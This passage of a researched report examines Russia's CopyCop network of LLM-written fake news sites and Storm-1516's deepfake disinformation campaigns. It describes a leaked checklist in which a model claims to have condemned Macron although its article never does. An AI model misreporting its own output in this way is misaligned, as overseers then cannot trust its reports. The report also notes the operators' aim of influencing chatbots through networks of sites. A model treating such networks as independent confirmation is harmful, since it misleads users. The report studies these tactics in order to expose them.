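The largest study of the leaks, *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026), covers CopyCop's French sites. It compares 2,646 articles that 84 sites published between December 2024 and December 2025 with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the press group that owns Ouest-France, a major French daily.

They had another LLM search the CopyCop articles for leaks, and it found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. It flagged 238 articles in total, or about 9 per cent:

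| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron |
| Claimed expertise | 81 | "expert with over 30 years of experience" |
| Stray English | 42 | "But may be que" |

These figures are rough because nobody checked the detector against human judgements. The claims of expertise came mainly from a single site. Some of the stray English may not come from a model, since one example is an invitation to subscribe by email, the kind of line that blogging software inserts automatically.

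The most informative leak is a checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, in which the model went through ten instructions and noted how it had handled each. In summary, they told it to:

1. extract the article from the source page;
2. rewrite it in French;
3. change the wording but keep the substance and the people;
4. leave out any mention of other media;
5. condemn Macron;
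6. condemn Zelensky;
7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership;
8. stress France's economic problems, if the article mentions them;
9. write positively about Putin;
10. add nobody who is absent from the original.

The checklist is strong evidence of the operators' instructions, but it is an unreliable guide to the article the model produced. It lists a "direct condemnation" of Macron among the model's additions and quotes the words "We firmly oppose" as proof. In the article, those words refer to conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears. The criticism of Zelensky is limited to a remark that his statements sometimes seem to contradict his promises. The article praises Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision", although its subject has nothing to do with him. Much of the rest warns readers against drawing hasty conclusions. If the operators relied on such checklists to monitor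 quality, they would have thought their articles were more hostile than they were.

Icard and colleagues argue that the operators applied a fixed set of instructions across the sites. The full list appears in only one article, but shorter leaks elsewhere and the text of the articles are consistent with it. On average, 11 per cent of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, against 32 per cent in the mainstream press. An instruction to leave out other media would tend to produce that gap. CopyCop's articles also used vaguer, more subjective language and became more negative in tone towards the end, and one accused Macron's government of ignoring the theft of expensive bicycles.

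The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The two collections differ in who or what wrote the articles, their political purpose and the kind of outlet, and any of these could reduce the number of quotations. Comparing each CopyCop article with its source article would be a better test because it would show which quotations the model removed. The CopyCop collection is also incomplete because sites were already disappearing while the researchers gathered it.

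### The rewriting test

Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model from the articles alone. Their method, called RAIDAR, assumes that an LLM asked to improve a text will change less if an LLM wrote it, because the text already follows patterns the model prefers. They gave every article to seven models with seven different requests, such as "Polish this text in French", and measured how similar each new version was to the original:

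similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. If a model changes "tax cut" to "tax cuts", that takes one insertion, and the longer text has eight characters (including the space), so the similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Changing "tax cut" to "pay cuts" takes two replacements and an insertion, so the similarity is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

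A model that produced CopyCop's articles should alter them less than it alters the mainstream ones. All three suspected Llama models altered CopyCop's articles less, but so did two models that nobody had suspected, Mistral and Zephyr, which is built on Mistral. Google's Gemma altered CopyCop's articles more, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

Mistral fitted best, so it is hard to treat the test as confirmation that CopyCop used Llama. CopyCop may have used both families, or the two may rewrite French in similar ways. The difference between the collections also accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation between articles. The test does make it less likely that CopyCop used the versions of Gemma or Qwen that the researchers tried. Running it on French articles from a known model would show how well it can distinguish the families. Testing more models is slow because each one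 needed an average of 95.5 hours on a high-end AI chip.

### How many people read the filler

CopyCop's output is large, though one widely available figure overstates it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* attributes to Recorded Future a rate of more than 19,000 articles a month. But Recorded Future had reported a running total of over 19,000 articles "as of March 2024", excluding DC Weekly. The operators had registered most of the sites between mid-January and late March 2024, so the monthly figure was probably still in the thousands.

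Recorded Future reported that by early June 2024 the AI-written articles on the 120 new sites had received little or no amplification on social media, except on one French site. Stories written by people did significantly better. This was an early measurement, taken when the sites were less than a month old, and it would have missed readers who arrived through search engines.

The operators may not know how many people read their sites either. Their first sites shared a visitor-counting tool, which investigators used to link the sites. The new sites did not use it, probably to avoid being linked in the same way.

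Recorded Future counted more than 300 new CopyCop sites in the first nine months of 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany and at least 141 posing as French outlets. Others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. Several of these still had their design template's default name, "The World Times". By September, only six of the 35 new American sites had carried a planted story or been mentioned on social media.

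The filler can be useful even if few people read it, because its main purpose is to be there when someone follows a link to a planted story and looks around the site. An idle site costs little to keep, and the operators can't know in advance which one they will need. Whether the filler makes planted stories more believable is an open question, because Wack and colleagues compared AI-written articles with copied ones, not a full site with an empty one. An experiment could show two groups the same planted story, with ordinary news around it for only one group, and compare how many people in each believe it.

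Like the reference sites that SDA proposed, CopyCop's sites may influence chatbots. Recorded Future warns that a chatbot could mistake several sites in the network for independent confirmation of a claim. Dougan has said openly that he wants to influence AI models.

The September 2025 count appears to be the latest for the whole network. All 84 French sites in the study by Icard and colleagues had shut down by August 2026. Lyndell (2026) writes in *Johnny on the spot* that, judging by his hacked messages, Dougan was short of money and largely forgotten in Moscow that year. But the operators had replaced their sites before. In May 2024, they began registering the 120 new ones the day after Recorded Future exposed the first twelve.

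## Fake videos and how they spread: Storm-1516

Storm-1516 supplies stories, usually with a video as proof, that can be planted on CopyCop's sites. Of the 77 operations that VIGINUM listed up to early March 2025, 35 attacked Ukraine, its leaders or people close to them. The most common theme, used in 14 operations, was that Volodymyr Zelensky and his circle had spent Western aid on luxuries such as a casino in Cyprus, a hotel in Courchevel and Hitler's car. The other 42 operations targeted Western politicians, Russian opposition figures in exile or elections, with at least 20 aimed at a particular vote.

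### Actors, forgeries and deepfakes

VIGINUM estimates that the operators hired people for more than half of the 77 operations, to record voice-overs, play whistleblowers or act in staged scenes. In September 2023 a woman who said she worked at Cartier in New York claimed that Olena Zelenska, Zelensky's wife, had spent over $1 million there. Fact-checkers identified her as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. One French-speaking man appeared in three operations. In one, he asked passers-by in Paris about a bridge that the city had supposedly renamed after the Red Army.

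The operators try to match the performer to the story. For example, a video about Ukraine recruiting Islamic State fighters has an Arabic-speaking narrator. But most performers just read a script, and many in the French and English videos have strong Eastern European accents.

The operators also forge documents to add detail to their stories. In July 2024 they circulated an invoice for a €4.5 million Bugatti that Zelenska had supposedly bought in France. Bugatti confirmed that the invoice was fake, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025). Another video showed a fake Independent article dated later than the video itself. Forgeries like these require only ordinary editing software.

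Storm-1516 has used AI-generated voices and faces since at least February 2024. Before that, its whistleblowers usually hid their faces. AI let the operators show a face, and it could be the face of a real person whom viewers could look up:

| False story | Proof offered | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zelenska's jewellery (2023) | Student posing as a Cartier employee | None needed |
| A CIA troll farm in Kyiv working against Donald Trump (April 2024) | Video of an insider | Synthetic voice, according to US intelligence |
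| A €100 "Macron bonus" for voters (June 2024) | Copy of a French coalition's campaign site | None needed |
| Zelenska's Bugatti (July 2024) | Invoice and video | None needed for the invoice; the video shows signs of AI |
| Barack Obama's part in the attempt to kill Trump (August 2024) | Three recordings of a "leaked" call | Probably cloned voices |
| Sexual abuse by Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president (October 2024) | Testimony from a real former pupil | Probably a generated likeness |

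Storm-1516 needed AI only when a story required a particular person's face or voice, since any actor could play an anonymous witness. The deepfakes may also involve actors. Darren Linvill, who tracks the operation at Clemson University, told NPR that it typically films a real actor and uses AI to swap the face. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) calls this a hallmark of Storm-1516.

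### From a throwaway account to the US Senate

Narrative laundering means passing a planted story through several outlets and accounts to hide its origin. The first post has no visible connection to Russia. VIGINUM found that in 45 of the 77 operations, the story first appeared on a throwaway account created or bought for the purpose. Three YouTube accounts that posted different stories in September 2023 had all been registered on the same day a year earlier, which suggests that the operators bought them from one supplier.

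Some of these accounts had a more elaborate history. "Jules Vincent", supposedly a freelance environmental journalist, shared articles about ecology for almost two weeks before accusing Zelensky and the financier George Soros of planning to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. He later thanked a pro-Russian account for sharing his video.

In at least 18 other cases, the story first appeared on a CopyCop site or one of the network's social media accounts. Since March 2024, the operators have increasingly used other people's accounts. One American influencer said he received $100 for posting a video about Haitians voting illegally. The payment came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist living in the Russian consulate in Sydney.

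The next step is often a paid article in a foreign news outlet. VIGINUM confirmed this step in at least half of the operations. On 29 July 2024, for example, a throwaway YouTube account posted a false sexual allegation about a visit to Nigeria by Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock. A Nigerian news site published an article about it the next day, and from 31 July other accounts could cite the Nigerian press. Several of the articles carried labels such as "sponsored", and one outlet, The South African, admitted taking about €620 from an intermediary for a story that Germany would let in 1.9 million Kenyan workers.

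CopyCop sites then repeat the story and cite the foreign article as their source. More than a hundred of them carried the Walz accusation. Pro-Russian influencers and paid accounts post the story on X. In 2024, a group of at least 194 fake users also posted such stories in the comment sections of Fox News, the Daily Mail and other outlets. Russian embassies and state media often join in later. VIGINUM thinks most of this later sharing is opportunistic rather than arranged by the operators.

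A story from November 2023 claimed that stolen aid had paid for $75 million worth of yachts. According to a BBC investigation that VIGINUM cites, it began on a YouTube channel with a handful of followers, and DC Weekly published it the next day with photographs and supposed sale documents. The brokers denied the sales. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the House of Representatives, shared the story, as Meduza notes, and JD Vance, then a senator, repeated it while arguing against aid.

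Vance and every other Republican senator voted against an aid package on 6 December, in a dispute over border security. The package would almost certainly have failed even without the yacht story. The story did give opponents of aid a vivid example to use in public.

SDA, the Doppelganger contractor that listed the yacht story among its own results, may have helped spread Storm-1516's stories without making them. In March 2024, Doppelganger's accounts promoted a Storm-1516 story that Zelensky had bought a house from King Charles. The same month, Storm-1516 claimed that the US State Department was running Doppelganger.

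### Germany, Moldova and Hungary

At least twelve of the 77 operations VIGINUM documented concerned the 2024 US election. Most attacked Kamala Harris and Tim Walz or invented election fraud, and some promoted Trump, who won. Within weeks, the operators turned to Germany. They began registering German web addresses on 19 November 2024, more than a month before the president dissolved parliament, and had more than a hundred by 5 January 2025. The first three stories attacked Robert Habeck, the Greens' candidate for chancellor. In February the operators attacked the conservative Friedrich Merz and claimed that ballot papers omitted the far-right AfD. Merz's party won, and the AfD came second, doubling its 2021 share of the vote.

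Moldova voted that September, and the party of its pro-European president, Maia Sandu, kept its majority. The Ukrainian Week reports that one post with a false story about Sandu got at least 2.3 million views and was still on X in June 2026 without a warning label.

Before Hungary's election in spring 2026, researchers at Clemson found commercial marketing accounts spreading Storm-1516's stories. Many had links to Nigeria or other African countries and had previously posted promotional material. The researchers concluded that someone was probably paying the accounts to do this. Viktor Orbán, whom Russia favoured, lost the election to Péter Magyar.

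### Armenia and the Baltic states

At least seven of the same marketing accounts appeared in campaigns against Armenia, where DFRLab examined 45 between June 2025 and June 2026. Most of the 45 attacked the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, before the June 2026 parliamentary election. They claimed, among other things, that he would hand over territory, ban statues of Jesus and accept 250,000 refugees.

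DFRLab counted 149.5 million views and 175,781 interactions on 475 posts from 15 of the campaigns, or about one interaction for every 850 views. The territory story had the most views, at 24 million. A story that Pashinyan's wife was seeing a Muslim man had only 7 million views but considerably more interactions per post, so view counts alone would give the wrong impression of which story people responded to most.

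English posts made up 91 per cent of the sample, and Armenian appeared in only two of the campaigns. Where DFRLab could identify an account's country, the United States accounted for 118 of 224 posts. DFRLab concludes that the operation was mainly meant to influence how foreigners and the Armenian diaspora saw the government. This is convincing for X, but the operation also had websites in Armenian. DFRLab examined 18 of them, and on 13 May, 15 of these published the same image within 45 minutes, in an article accusing Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". The websites were evidently meant to reach Armenian readers too, and the figures from X don't measure how many they reached.

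More than half of the stories appeared first in established Turkish media, which Storm-1516's accounts then cited as independent confirmation. DFRLab found no technical link between these outlets and the operation and did not establish that the outlets knowingly took part. Real outlets are more useful than invented ones for laundering false stories because readers can check that the outlets exist.

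In the summer of 2026, about two months before Latvia's parliamentary election, the operation turned to the Baltic states. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) identifies four false stories between 30 July and 17 August, intended to weaken foreign confidence in the ability of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to defend themselves and support Ukraine. Two of the campaigns used cloned sites, as Doppelganger had since 2022.

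### The US midterms

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, an X account created the previous month posted two videos making a false accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. NPR reported that fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three large accounts with a record of spreading Storm-1516 stories posted one of the videos, and other accounts began pasting it into replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views for that video within 24 hours. By the evening of 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had removed their posts.

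NPR did not name the candidate, but its description fits the videos about James Talarico in Texas, in which a supposed former student speaks to the camera. Graphika judged that the videos were probably made with AI. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, reports that Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist at Dartmouth College, reached the same view of the Talarico material. The story also covers a video about Sherrod Brown in Ohio, which Farid called a "fairly low-tech fake". The video imitated a newscast and attributed an allegation to a former intern, who said she had never made it. Copies of the videos were still online a week after the Talarico material first appeared, some with hundreds of shares.

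YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) adds a third target, Troy Jackson in Maine. It reports that the Brown and Jackson videos used real local news broadcasts dubbed with synthetic voices. This takes less work than inventing a programme, and viewers in the state may recognise the presenter.

Other fakes from the same weeks may have come from different operations. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes a campaign of celebrity deepfakes that two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees attributed to Russia, but that attribution alone does not link the videos to Storm-1516.

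### How many fakes there are

The Ukrainian Week's count of more than 1,000 AI-generated Storm-1516 videos in the first quarter of 2026, which it attributes to Microsoft, is probably a mistake. The article says that over 40 per cent of the videos' narratives targeted support for Ukraine and about a third targeted elections, almost exactly the proportions that Bloomberg reported for its own collection of some 190 stories since August 2023. A thousand videos in a quarter would also mean more than ten a day, whereas new material appeared "almost daily" in late March and early April, when the operation was unusually busy, according to Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's findings.

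A similar number appears in reporting on another campaign. In Euronews' *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (2026), the detection company Sensity AI reports more than 1,000 videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers and says it had identified a core set of 60 as manipulated with AI. The figure may have been attributed to the wrong campaign. Bloomberg's finding that in early 2026 Storm-1516 produced stories at twice the previous year's rate is better supported.

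NewsGuard's figures are also easy to misread. Its estimate of 64 million views covered all material from Dougan and his associates, including CopyCop. According to the Odessa Journal, NewsGuard attributed 24 false claims to Storm-1516 for 2025 and 15 to the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. The Ukrainian Week describes this as Storm-1516 having "outperformed" them. But a count of claims doesn't show how many people saw them, and RT and Sputnik also publish a lot of propaganda in the form of slanted opinion or selective reporting.

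### Whether it works

Some of the stories have spread well beyond Russia's usual audience. The Walz video passed five million views on X in less than a day. Storm-1516 also claimed that Ukraine had murdered an Egyptian journalist who never existed. Researchers at Clemson found the story in 35 per cent of X posts containing the word "Zelensky" during the 48 hours after it first appeared, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that Americans who did not know the source had shared some of the fakes in outrage, according to Fortune (2024).

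These figures still overstate the operation's organic reach, because bots and paid accounts produce some of the posts behind a figure like 35 per cent. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* reports that in late 2025 a fake video presented as the work of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau drew 4 million views across 4,300 posts. But 1.8 million of those views came in one day from a single pro-Kremlin account, many of whose followers presumably disliked Zelensky already.

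Linvill thinks reinforcing such beliefs is the realistic aim. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, argues that the last fakes before an election are meant to affect turnout by making voters angry or afraid. If she is right, a study that measured only changes in opinion would miss any effect on turnout.

VIGINUM concluded in 2025 that Storm-1516 posed a "significant threat" to online public debate in France and across Europe. The agency based this conclusion on the operation's methods, its visibility and its links to people close to the Russian government. The conclusion is a reason to take the operation seriously, though its effect on votes may have been small. An agency responsible for warning the public has to act before anyone can measure an effect.

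Election results are even weaker evidence of the campaigns' effect. If judged by who won, much the same methods succeeded in America in 2024 and failed in Hungary in 2026, but domestic politics could explain both results. Big Take's *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), a Bloomberg podcast, mentions the doubling of the AfD's vote share in Germany as a sign that disinformation probably moved some voters. But polls had put the party just below 20 per cent before the German campaign began, close to its final result of 20.8 per cent, so most of its gains since 2021 came too early for the campaign to explain them.

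A candidate's defeat also doesn't show that an operation failed at its other aims. An English-language story about Pashinyan might lower an American's opinion of Armenia without reaching any Armenian voters.

### Fewer official warnings

In 2024, US authorities publicly attributed several of Storm-1516's election videos to Russia. Since then, according to Big Take, the government has dismantled the units that countered foreign disinformation at the FBI, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had helped identify Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos.

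The government was still collecting intelligence. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats, told reporters in October 2026 that they had seen a recent classified report on foreign election meddling. It described Russia as opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Himes added that nothing indicated interference with the voting itself. Because voters heard this from two members of the party that the best-known fakes targeted, some Republicans would have had reason to discount it.

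Universities and companies filled part of the gap. They linked the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 within days, partly because known accounts had shared them. That method depends on the operators reusing accounts, which they could stop doing. Outside researchers also rarely see payments or private messages, which can identify who ordered a video. Community notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate, are an unreliable substitute, since fewer than 20 per cent of the nearly 200 fakes that Bloomberg identified carried one. X banned Johnny Midnight, the account that had posted the most Storm-1516 stories, after Bloomberg asked about it, but the account was back a week later with its more than 630,000 followers.
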